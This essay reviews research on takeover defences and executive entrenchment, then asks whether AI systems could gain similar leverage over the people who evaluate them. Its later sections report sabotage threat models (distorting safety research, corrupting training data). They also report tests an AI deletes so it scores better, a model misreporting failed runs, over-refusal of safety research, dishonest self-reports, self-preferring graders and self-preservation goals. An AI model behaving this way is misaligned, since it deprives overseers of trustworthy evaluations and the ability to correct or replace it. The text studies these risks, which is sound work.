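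That figure is surprisingly high, because companies disclose their defences and share prices should already have reflected any harm from them. Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Charles Wang later found that the extra return disappeared after the 1990s, and suggested that investors had learned to price the defences correctly. The extra return could also have come from something else about the 1990s, such as which industries did well.

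Bebchuk, Cohen and Allen Ferrell argued in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009) that only six of the 24 provisions mattered. Companies with more of the six were worth less, while the other 18 provisions showed no such pattern. Their "entrenchment index" counts how many of the six a company has: staggered boards, poison pills, limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws, supermajority requirements for mergers, supermajority requirements for charter changes, and golden parachutes, which are large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. Golden parachutes fit awkwardly in the index because an executive who expects a large payment has less reason to resist a takeover.

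Bebchuk and Cohen had already studied staggered boards separately in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005). They found that from 1995 to 2002, companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q, a measure of value that is roughly the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. Olubunmi Faleye found the same in *Classified Boards, Firm Value, and Managerial Entrenchment* (2007), and also found that staggered boards shielded chief executives from dismissal for poor performance. The finding on dismissals is closer to direct evidence of entrenchment than a low share price is.

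These studies mainly compare different companies, and a company may adopt defences because it is already weak. In an invented example, one company has a Q of 2.0 and annual elections. Another company's Q has fallen from 1.6 to 1.2. Fearing a takeover, it adopts a staggered board, and its Q then recovers to 1.3. Comparing the two companies today suggests that a staggered board lowers Q by 0.7, but comparing the second company before and after adoption suggests that it raises Q by 0.1.

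Neither number is necessarily the true effect. The second company could have recovered just as well with annual elections, or it might have reached 1.5 if its managers had still feared a takeover bid. Researchers therefore looked for events outside the companies' control that changed how well staggered boards worked.

### The Airgas rulings

In February 2010, Air Products made a hostile offer for Airgas, an industrial gas company with a pill and a staggered board. That September, Air Products won three board seats, and shareholders passed its proposed bylaw moving the next annual meeting to January 2011. Under the bylaw, Air Products could win a majority after four months instead of a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the bylaw in October, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that decision in November because the bylaw would have cut short directors' terms meant to last about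 three years.

The October ruling weakened staggered boards at other Delaware companies too, and the November ruling restored them. If investors thought staggered boards were harmful, the affected companies' shares should have risen relative to others in October and fallen in November. Cohen and Wang found this pattern in *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (2013).

In *Do Staggered Boards Harm Shareholders?* (2017), Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov found that Cohen and Wang's result was no longer statistically significant once they left out a few very small companies. Cohen and Wang replied the same year, in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, that it held up in a wide range of other checks. Their design deals well with the problem of weak companies choosing defences. But it relies on price movements over a few days, when investors also had to guess whether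 the first ruling would survive an appeal. It also measures investors' expectations about the effects of staggered boards, which may have been wrong.

Airgas is a poor example of a takeover defence protecting bad managers. Air Products had raised its offer to $70 a share by early 2011, when the Court of Chancery let Airgas keep its pill, although the judge thought the pill had served its purpose. Air Products then withdrew. In November 2015, Airgas agreed to sell to the French company Air Liquide for $143 a share, about twice the rejected offer, while the S&P 500 had risen by about half.

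The three directors Air Products had nominated also came to agree that $70 was too low. They may have learned from inside the company what it was really worth. But much of their information came from the managers whose jobs were at stake, so their change of mind could also reflect managers' control over information. The later sale price supports the first explanation, though nobody could have been sure of it in 2011.

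### Comparing each company with itself

*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), by Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe, followed companies from 1978 to 2015 as they adopted or dropped staggered boards. A company's value tended to rise after it adopted one and fall after it dropped one, the opposite of what Bebchuk and Cohen had found. The pattern was stronger at companies that did more research, or that depended more on long relationships with employees, customers or suppliers. This fits the argument that some protection helps a company keep long-term commitments. Cremers, Litov and Sepe also found that companies tended to have low values before they adopted staggered boards, and concluded that this explained Bebchuk and Cohen's result.

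Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon tested both sides' claims with data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013. They first repeated Bebchuk and Cohen's comparison and also found that companies with staggered boards were worth less. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for other features of each company, in particular the rest of the entrenchment index. Companies with staggered boards often have other defences, so the earlier comparison may have attributed the effect of those defences to the staggered board.

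They then repeated the method that Cremers, Litov and Sepe had used to compare each company with itself over time, and again got a result similar to the original. This method gives each company one baseline value for the whole period, which is a strong assumption over 23 years. For example, a software company might have been small and fast-growing in 1992, with a staggered board and a high Q. By 2012 it might be large and slow-growing, with a lower Q, and have switched to annual elections because investors demanded them. Under this method, some of the fall in value would look like an effect of the switch, even though it happened because the company matured.

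Amihud and colleagues therefore split the data into two shorter periods and gave each company a separate baseline in each. They then found that staggered boards had no significant effect in either period. They also found none when they used a statistical technique meant to correct for companies choosing their own board structure.

Cremers, Sepe and Masconale replied in *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?* (2019) that these tests had too little statistical power, so they would probably miss a real effect. Companies seldom change their board structure, so a shorter period contains few changes to study. Suppose a staggered board adds 3% to a company's value, and the estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. A conventional test would detect the effect only about 32% of the time. With half as much data, the standard error would rise to about 2.8 points and the detection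 rate would fall to about 18%.

To check for this problem, Cremers and colleagues added a known effect to artificial datasets that resembled the real one. The tests that Amihud and colleagues used often missed it. A different test, which relates changes in a company's value to changes in its board structure, detected it more reliably and seldom reported an effect in datasets that had none. In the real data, that test again linked staggered boards to higher value.

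This is a fair objection to treating "no significant effect" as "no effect", but a more powerful test does not show what caused the rise in value. If companies tend to adopt staggered boards when their value is unusually low, some will recover afterwards whatever they do, and a more powerful test will also be better at detecting that recovery.

Both sides agree that the low value of companies with staggered boards is poor evidence that staggered boards lower value. Amihud and colleagues found that companies with worse past performance were more likely to have a staggered board. They think the effect of a staggered board varies from company to company, and they advise against a general rule. Bebchuk's side has pressed companies to abolish staggered boards, while Cremers and Sepe have proposed making them nearly mandatory.

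Takeover defences could protect poor managers even if their average effect on company value is near zero. If a staggered board adds 5% to the value of a research company and takes 5% from a badly run one, the average effect is zero, but the second company's managers still keep their jobs at shareholders' expense. To test for this, a study would have to identify badly run companies before they adopted the defence, and most of these studies do not.

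### Laws that imposed protection on companies

In 1990 the British conglomerate BTR made a hostile bid for Norton, a Massachusetts manufacturer. The state responded with a law that gave every public company incorporated there a staggered board unless it opted out. Most of them were not facing a bidder, so the law worked somewhat like an experiment on the effects of staggered boards.

Robert Daines, Shelley Xin Li and Wang studied the Massachusetts law in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (2021). After the law, Massachusetts companies became more valuable and more profitable, invested more, and produced more and better patents. These gains were concentrated in innovative companies, especially those that stock analysts and investors watched closely. Wang also co-wrote the Airgas study, which suggested the opposite. Both results could be right, because the Massachusetts study suggests that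 protection helps young companies whose work is hard for outsiders to judge, and many Delaware companies are not like that.

The study covers only Massachusetts, which had many technology and biotech companies that were about to enter a very good decade. Comparing them with similar companies elsewhere can remove only part of that advantage.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found much less favourable effects in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), which used state takeover laws much as their work on pay had. These laws stopped a hostile bidder from merging with its target for several years after buying a large stake. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state that passed it, but companies often operate in other states. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare factories in the same local economy, such as two in Ohio, when a new law protected the owner of only one of them.

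Protected companies paid their workers more, especially office staff. They closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. Their managers seem to have avoided difficult decisions of every kind, rather than building empires as critics of entrenched managers often expect. The higher wages might be good for workers, and managers could even have been keeping the kind of promises that Shleifer and Summers described. But if such promises had made workers more committed, productivity should have risen.

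Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry questioned this kind of evidence in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018). The protection a company gained from a new law depended on the defences it already had, the other laws in its state, and court rulings on pills. A company that could already rely on a strong pill gained little from a law that delayed mergers. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws, often because a bidder was pursuing them, so the protection was not imposed on those companies. When Karpoff and Wittry allowed for these differences in nine earlier studies that used state takeover laws, the conclusions changed substantially.

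The quiet-life result may still hold, but this criticism makes it less certain. The same doubt applies to the previous section's finding that executives' pay rose by about 5% after such laws, because it relies on the same kind of comparison. Karpoff and Wittry's argument also explains why researchers can get opposite results from laws that seem alike. Massachusetts imposed a defence that most boards could not have adopted without a shareholder vote, whereas laws that delayed mergers added to protection that many companies already had.

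### When a pill matters

In *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills* (2019), Emiliano Catan examined pills that boards adopt when no bidder is in sight. Like earlier researchers, he found that companies with such pills had lower values. But their values had generally fallen before they adopted the pills, so it was weak companies that adopted them, much as with staggered boards. Adopting or dropping a pill made no clear difference to value afterwards.

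Catan's result does not show that pills are harmless. A company without a pill today can adopt one tomorrow, so studies of companies with and without pills compare two groups that have nearly the same protection from takeovers. To measure the full effect of pills, a study would have to include companies whose boards could not adopt them, and no study of individual American companies can do that. The main question for shareholders is therefore how far courts let boards go in using pills.

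Delaware's courts set a limit on poison pills in the 2021 *Williams Companies* case. The pipeline company Williams had adopted a pill in March 2020, after the pandemic and a fall in oil prices sharply lowered its share price. A stake of only 5% would trigger the pill, and investors who acted in parallel counted as a single holder even if they had no agreement. The company faced no takeover bid or activist campaign, but its directors wanted to keep activists away during a difficult period.

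The Court of Chancery struck the pill down in February 2021, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision later that year. The Court of Chancery held that a general worry about shareholder activism could not justify a pill. The directors had also worried that an investor might build a large stake before having to disclose it, but the court found this pill far too broad for that concern. A Delaware board can still use a pill to refuse an actual bid, as Airgas shows, but after *Williams* it is much harder to use one against shareholders who only want to campaign for change. This protects contests like Engine No. 1's at Exxon, where a tiny shareholder won board seats by persuading larger ones. A pill that treats cooperating shareholders as one holder makes it risky for them even to discuss such a campaign.

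### Tesla's three-year terms and automatic votes

Most large American companies now elect all their directors every year, but Tesla still has a staggered board. Musk, board chair Robyn Denholm and director JB Straubel all won new three-year terms in December 2026. They do not face another election until 2029 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*). Shareholders who become unhappy with Denholm in 2027 can vote against other directors that year, but not against her.

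Tesla's board has said it will not bring back proposals to end its staggered terms or drop the company's special-majority rules. A 2025 attempt won the support of only 39.4% of all Tesla's shares, below the level it needed. Holders of only 73.6% of the shares took part, so a little over half of the participating shares were in favour. When a rule counts support as a percentage of all shares, not voting has the same effect as voting no.

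Many small shareholders don't vote. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, gives turnout of about 30% for individual investors and 77% for institutions. Suppose individuals own 40% of a company and institutions own the rest. At those rates, the holders of about 58% of all shares would vote, so a change that needs two-thirds of all shares would fail even if everyone who voted supported it.

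Tesla has found a way to bring in these missing votes for the board. On 29 September 2026, SEC staff said in a letter that they would not recommend enforcement action over a programme in which individual investors give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. The programme was due to start with the vote after the December meeting. Sidley's *SEC Grants No Action Relief for Retail Voting Program* (2025) describes the first such letter, which the staff sent to Exxon a year earlier. Tesla's version lets shareholders join at any time, and the staff said that any company could copy it.

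Investors have to sign up, and the only instruction they can give is to vote as the board recommends. They can apply it to every vote, or exclude contested director elections and votes on mergers and similar deals. According to Lambert, Tesla submits the votes as soon as it files its final proxy statement, before shareholders have received it. Investors can still change their vote on any proposal or leave the programme free of charge, and they get a reminder at least once a year.

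The SEC staff's letter to Goldman Sachs a day earlier, *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026), gives more detail on how investors can leave a similar programme. They can cancel their instruction for all future meetings or override it on a single proposal by using the ordinary voting materials. The yearly reminder must tell them that they are enrolled, what instruction they gave, and that they can cancel or override it. Goldman also had to promise that enrolment would not affect its employees' pay or promotion. Hunter reports that current employees and former partners hold more than 7.6% of the bank's shares, so pressure on staff could have brought in many votes.

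A modest number of enrolments could decide a close vote. In a company with 100 shares, individuals might own 30 and institutions 70. At the usual turnout, individuals would cast 9 votes and institutions 54. If institutions split 30 to 24 against the board and individuals split 6 to 3 in its favour, the board would lose by 33 votes to 30. If the owners of 4 of the 21 unvoted individual shares had enrolled, the board would win by 34 to 33.

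In 1931, Means described small shareholders who signed their votes over to a committee that management had appointed. A standing instruction can likewise hand over an investor's votes at every future meeting until the investor cancels it, including meetings at which the directors recommend their own re-election. It makes a majority harder for challengers to win but, unlike a staggered board, doesn't delay anyone who wins one. It could also matter for Tesla's possible merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reports that a deal would need the support of more than half of all Tesla's shares, so votes from shareholders who would otherwise not vote would be especially valuable.

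Supporters of these programmes point out that they are voluntary and raise turnout among people who already tend to side with management. The shareholder activist James McRitchie called Tesla's version "blatantly one-sided" and argued that investors should be able to give standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as limits on executive pay. In guidance issued on 8 October, SEC staff said that companies need not offer an instruction to vote against the board. Under some conditions, a company may, but need not, let investors follow an outside adviser's recommendations instead.

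## Three views on whether an AI system could gain an executive's leverage

Executives can influence the boards that evaluate them because they help choose directors, befriend them, control much of what the board reads, and know things a successor would not. An AI system working inside an organization has some of these advantages and lacks others. Few writers have directly compared executives with AI systems, so much of the argument comes from work on related questions.

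Some work suggests that an AI system could gain leverage comparable to an executive's. Other writers doubt the comparison, mainly because an organization can copy, test and replace software far more easily than a person. Still others think the leverage belongs to people, such as the vendor that sells the system or the manager who chose it.

### An AI system could gain comparable leverage

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats something close to this as one of its main risks. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses the word "sabotage" for cases where a model autonomously uses its access within an organization to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organization's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. The report's example is a model that distorts the findings of safety research, either by accident or in pursuit of dangerous goals.

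Safety research helps a developer decide whether to keep, restrict or replace a model, so a model that altered the results could gain leverage over that decision. But the definition covers only influence that could contribute to a catastrophe. A model that avoided being replaced by flattering a manager would have leverage but wouldn't meet the definition.

Anthropic already uses its models in work of this kind. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was helping with research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without a person operating it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes similar uses of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. That model could not manage access controls, which determine who may use which systems, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about. These included deliberately doing poor safety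 research and corrupting the training data of future models, which would be a little like a chief executive shaping a successor.

Anthropic was describing what a model might do, and rated the risk very low in both reports. In August it raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the February report, Anthropic considered serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did. It considered harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with as little supervision as senior employees.

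An AI system can gain leverage without intending to. Suppose a company asks a system to tidy up a set of tests, and it removes several that keep crashing, which happen to be tests it would have failed. Its score rises, so managers decide to keep the system. It had no plan to protect itself, but it changed its evaluators' decision without performing any better.

Anthropic's February definition covered innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April version excluded "honest mistakes". It still counted the unintended side effects of misaligned actions, meaning actions that break the model's guidelines or are otherwise plainly undesirable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticised the August report for concentrating on intentional harm, since a model pursuing its own ends can also corrupt research incidentally. Excluding honest mistakes may make sense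 in a study of misaligned models, but an organization that wants to know whether it can trust its evaluations has to include them, because a wrong result misleads it whatever the cause.

Executives can also gain leverage without planning to, as Sam Altman may have done through the loyalty of OpenAI's employees.

An AI system could also become expensive to replace by doing a lot of work. Suppose a company expects its current system to be worth $50 million over the next three years and a rival to be worth $56 million. If switching costs $2 million, the company gains $4 million by changing. A year later, the current system has written most of the company's software in a style that staff find hard to follow, and switching would cost $9 million. If the other figures are the same, the company should now keep the worse system. Shleifer and Vishny described the same problem in executives' investments,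 but here it can arise without anyone choosing the software to protect the system's position.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes pressures that could give AI systems leverage like an executive's across whole societies, even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose out to competitors that hand more control to AI. AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to check what they do. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make it harder to return the work to people later.

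These pressures make AI in general hard to remove, rather than any particular system. A bank that has let its analysts go can still switch AI vendors, but it may no longer be able to restrict what AI does, because it has no staff left to do the work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters less inside a single organization, which can come to depend on the AI it already has.

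An AI system can have this kind of influence without a formal position. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. Managers who can judge an AI system only from reports it helped write keep their formal authority but lose some of their real authority. They may also grow fond of a system they talk to every day, or feel lost without it, and so find it hard to oppose, as directors do with a chief executive they like.

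*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the standard theory of shareholders and managers fits AI agents well, because agents often know things their users don't and may pursue different goals from them. It also cites evidence that some agents acquire goals such as self-preservation and will deceive people to achieve those goals.

### Why the comparison might fail

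An AI system has no office, employment contract or vote. It cannot sit on a nominating committee, and no staggered board or poison pill protects it. An organization can stop using the system immediately without paying severance, unless it has agreed otherwise with the vendor.

It can also learn much more about the system before deciding. In the model of dismissals described earlier, a board still has 40% of its initial uncertainty about a chief executive after 15 years, because each year brings only one noisy result. Suppose one test of an AI system is as noisy as one year of company profits. An organization could run 990 independent tests in a few days, and the same formula would leave it with

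10 ÷ (10 + 990) = 1%

of its initial uncertainty. It could also give a rival system the same work and compare the results. A board can never see how the past five years would have gone under another chief executive, but an organization can run last month's work through both systems. If the new one disappoints, it can usually go back to the old one, provided the vendor still offers it.

The 1% figure depends on the tests being independent and resembling real work. If all 990 contain the same mistake, running more of them will not reveal it. More tests will also not reveal a problem if the system behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, or if it helped write the tests. Running many tests therefore protects an organization best when someone other than the system controls the evaluation infrastructure.

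Competition is another reason to expect less leverage. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, ask how large AI systems' agency rents might be, meaning what the systems could gain from being hard to monitor. These rents tend to be larger when tasks are complex, when the agent has private information and when competition is weak. An AI system is much easier to copy than an experienced employee's skills, so competition among systems might keep rents low. An AI system would probably not earn a wage, but its rent could be extra computing power for its own purposes. A system that its owner switches off after each task would have little chance to accumulate anything.

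In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson responded to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI systems might seek influence until people lost control. Hanson argued that this fear does not fit the large economic literature on agents who fail their principals. He also thought the burden of argument should lie with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. Bebchuk and Fried, writing about executives, place the burden on the opposite side.

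Carlier and Davidson doubt that the literature can settle the question. After searching widely and asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. These models' results also depend heavily on the details of each situation. They read Christiano's scenario as requiring only ordinary rents, which AI systems could accumulate and later use against people. Agency theory estimates how much rent an agent can extract, but doesn't predict what the agent will do with it.

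A more basic difference is that people decide what an AI system is for, whereas an executive arrives with private interests that the board has to work around. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, because the designer sets it. If designers could set goals perfectly, a system would have no reason to try to keep its position.

But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that designers will routinely give AI systems the wrong goals, for much the same reasons that no contract can cover every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. In a part of their argument they call speculative, they add that a more advanced system that expects people to rewrite its goal might withhold information to stop them. Its designers might then have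 to "buy out" the system by rewarding it for accepting the change, much like the severance pay that gets some executives to leave quietly.

The case against comparing AI systems to executives seems strongest for systems that do separate, checkable jobs, such as translating documents. A company can test several translation systems on the same texts and switch within a week. The case is weaker for a system that helps run the company's own research, because good research is harder to judge and the system may have built some of the tools used to judge it.

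### Whether AI directors would be more independent

If AI systems lack the motives that make people loyal or self-interested, they might be better evaluators than human directors. *The Independence Illusion* (Resnick, 2026) defends a proposal by the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li to appoint AI systems as independent directors with voting rights. Such a director would have no friends on the board and no career to protect, so it could criticise a deal without worrying about renomination.

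Resnick argues that current rules cannot produce this kind of independence, because directors usually need management's approval to join the board and belong to the same social circles as the managers. His main example is the payments company Block, whose board approved a $300 million purchase of Tidal, a struggling music-streaming company. Tidal's owner, the musician Jay-Z, was a friend of Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. A court called the purchase "by all accounts, a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit.

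Resnick accepts that an AI director could inherit its designers' biases, but he thinks the relevant comparison is with human directors, whose biases are harder to find and correct. He argues that engineers can test and fix an algorithm, whereas nobody can fix the bias that comes from friendship. Delaware law currently requires directors to be human.

In the main reply, *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) argue that even well-programmed technology leaves conflicts of interest inside a company unchanged, so the key question is whether the person who selects or controls the technology has a conflict. A chief executive who helps choose the AI director or the firm that maintains it could influence the board much as before. Overconfidence in the technology might even make the problem worse.

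This reply seems persuasive, partly because Resnick's own criticism of human directors also applies to AI directors. If selection creates dependence, it matters who selects the system. Shareholders could easily correct a biased AI director, but a chief executive with access to its settings could also make it more lenient overnight, which would be hard to do with a stubborn human.

### The leverage belongs to people

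Enriques and Zetzsche's argument also applies to AI systems in other jobs. In a shorter version of the article, they warn that new technology could make it easier for managers to pursue their own agendas. On this view, asking whether an AI system has entrenched itself distracts from asking who benefits when an organization keeps it.

The vendor may gain leverage from an AI system. It may store a customer's data in a format that rivals cannot read, offer a discount for a five-year contract, or supply the tests that show its product doing well. The manager who sponsored the purchase may also gain leverage. That manager's reputation now depends on the system, and he or she may choose the tests, present the results and explain away the failures. In Ferreira and Li's related model of private AI advisers, the AI makes chief executives' jobs safer but gains nothing itself.

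A decision by JPMorgan in January 2026 shows how this could work. *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) describes how the bank's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, replaced the voting advisers ISS and Glass Lewis in the United States with an internal AI system called Proxy IQ. The bank called the move an industry first, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). *JPMorgan ends proxy advisers* (Private Banker International) reports that Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. It therefore guides votes on other companies' directors and executive pay, though people keep the formal authority to cast them.

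In *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, Sadowsky (2026) argues that using AI to decide votes moves human judgement to an earlier stage, where outsiders are less likely to see it. People still decide how to design the model, what data to use, how much weight to give each factor and when to override the result. Sadowsky, who sits on several company boards, worries that challenges to managers will become quieter and harder to trace.

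In an invented example, a voting system scores directors out of ten and recommends voting against anyone below five. A director scores 2 for controlling executive pay and 8 for the company's returns. If pay counts for 60% of the total, the score is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4

and the system recommends a vote against. If pay counts for 40%, the score is 5.6 and the recommendation changes. Whoever sets that weight can affect votes at thousands of companies without discussing any of them.

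JPMorgan also sells banking services to companies whose directors it votes on, so it could have reasons to favour a lenient setting. That conflict of interest existed before Proxy IQ, and ISS and Glass Lewis also had to choose weights. The example shows where people could exert influence through such a system, but it is not evidence that the bank has misused Proxy IQ.

This view explains less when nobody wanted the outcome. In the earlier example, neither the vendor nor the manager asked the system to delete the tests. The manager might be responsible for failing to check, but responsibility is different from leverage, and dismissing the manager would not restore the tests.

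### Comparing the means of influence

| Means of influence | Chief executive | AI system inside an organization |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluators | Suggests directors and can object to others | Appoints nobody, but copies of it or related models may grade its work |
| Controlling what evaluators know | Has staff who prepare the board's papers | May write tests, code and reports, though others can repeat the tests |
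| Raising the replacement cost | Keeps key relationships and favours investments that others would run less well | May leave software and routines that depend on it, unless a successor can take them over easily |
| Personal ties | Has friends on the board and directors who feel grateful | Staff may become attached to it or rely on it |
| Favours | Can support higher directors' fees or company donations | Has no money to offer, though its vendor may give discounts |
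| Formal protection | Has a contract, severance pay and sometimes takeover defences | Has none, though its vendor may have a long contract |
| Influencing the succession | Can promote or block a deputy | May help to produce a later model's training data |
| Support from others | May have loyal employees and investors | May have loyal users, as well as a vendor and a sponsoring manager with something to lose |

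Executives and AI systems are most alike in their control of information and in replacement cost, and least alike in formal protection and favours. In several rows of the table, an AI system's position depends on what its vendor or sponsor does.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts an organization could check, such as how much of the evaluation infrastructure the system helps build or run, and whether anyone independent would notice if its contribution distorted the results. If the evaluators write their own tests and keep them out of the system's reach, the system has little control over what they know.

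Another open question is how hard it is to replace an AI system after a year or two of use. An organization could find out by giving part of the work to a rival system for a month and another part to people. If the rival system can do the work but the people can't, the organization depends on AI but not on its current system. Restricting AI would then be much harder than changing vendors.

It also matters whether systems behave the same in tests as in ordinary use, because repeated testing is much less reassuring if they don't. It matters too whether they act to avoid replacement when nobody has told them to. But even a system with no wish to survive could gain leverage by accident, so evidence that systems have no such wish would only partly answer the concern.

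Finally, an organization that has kept a poor system could ask whether the system would have received a fair evaluation under a different manager or vendor. If so, the leverage probably belonged to people. If the evaluation would have gone wrong in the same way whoever was in charge, the leverage probably came from the system itself.

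## Evidence on AI systems' influence over their own evaluation

AI developers now use their own models to build, run and grade many of the tests that determine what happens to those models. Some of that work has gone wrong, mostly because of how developers trained the models or staff choices. Deliberate attempts by models to influence an evaluation are rarer, and the best-known ones happened in staged experiments.

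### Helping to build and report the tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how the company tested the model. Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could use such work to influence how people measured it. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

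Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It believed its standard training was unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the tests that found nothing may have run on code the model had helped repair. Anthropic also had reports from people who used the model and results from outside testers, which this problem affects less.

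Neither of the two reasons covers honest mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one that occurred when the research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text those models could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's staff noticed because they were grading the work. A manager who relied on the report to choose between models might have rejected a good one because of a fault in the test. Newer models' work still needs this kind of checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

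Models can also hinder evaluation by refusing to help with it. The UK government's AI Security Institute told Anthropic that two Claude 4.5 models had refused some requests to help with research. In Anthropic's own test, the 4.5 models refused around 60% of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. One request that Opus 4.6 refused was for software to make tests look more like ordinary use. Its stated reason was that the software would undermine safety evaluations, although the purpose was to improve them.

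That refusal looks suspicious because developers could use more realistic tests on Claude too, but excessive caution from training is the more likely explanation. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs that the model had classified the request as harmful and no signs that it was making a false excuse.

By May, Anthropic was also using a model to check its written account of the tests. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, staff gave Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, a near-final draft of their assessment and access to many internal discussions, then asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. Such a reviewer can read far more than a company director could, but it isn't as independent as an outside auditor should be, because Anthropic built it and decided what it could see.

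Managers also depend on what models report about their own work. Anthropic tested how often models gave dishonest reports after coding sessions, and Opus 4.8 did so about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview and a seventeenth as often as an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6. This is a large improvement, though only on one test. The results also show that the model Anthropic chose as a reviewer was noticeably less reliable about its own work than the model it reviewed.

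### Grading related models

Anthropic often has one Claude model grade another, and the grader may be too lenient because both are Claude models. To measure this, researchers asked models to score transcripts from 0 to 10 for how safely an AI system had behaved. They told the grader that either Claude or another company's model had produced each transcript. In fact, all the transcripts came from one model that was not among the graders, so only the label could explain a higher score for "Claude".

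In February, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured Claude, especially when the instructions reminded them that they were Claude. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, that model's bias was also below 0.2 points. Opus 4.7 had a small but statistically significant bias, which reached 0.4 points in one version of the test. Anthropic detected no bias in Opus 4.8.

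Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to grade how well Opus 4.8 followed the company's written principles for Claude. Opus 4.8 scored highest, or statistically tied for highest, on all 15 measures. The other models compared were also versions of Claude, so a general preference for Claude would have raised every score without changing the order. But a preference for models that reason like the grader could have changed the order. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility but did not think bias explained much of the result.

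The label test does not show whether a model prefers its own style of writing when it hasn't been told who the author is. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Each model wrote a new version of the summary at the top of a résumé, then compared it with the original and judged which was stronger.

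Xu and colleagues measured bias as the gap between how often a model chose its own version and how often it chose the other:

gap = share of choices for its own version − share for the other version

After adjustment for writing quality, the major models favored their own versions by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model chooses its own version about 91% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own.

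Part of the gap could still reflect better writing, because the adjustment relied on features such as length, tone and vocabulary, and on human ratings of a small sample. The results were much less consistent when models compared their own work with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 28 points and to those of LLaMA 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, by 69. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3-70B did not consistently prefer their own work to other models'.

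More capable models are not necessarily fairer judges. Xu and colleagues found particularly strong bias against human writing in the larger models. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater ability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Anthropic's largest models did better than its smallest on the label test, but a model that ignores a label may still favor a familiar style.

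The behavior in these studies is very different from choosing one's evaluators. A chief executive who recommends a friend for the board picks a person who will later vote on the chief executive's job. The models only chose between pieces of text and had nothing to gain from the choice, and staff decided which model would do the grading.

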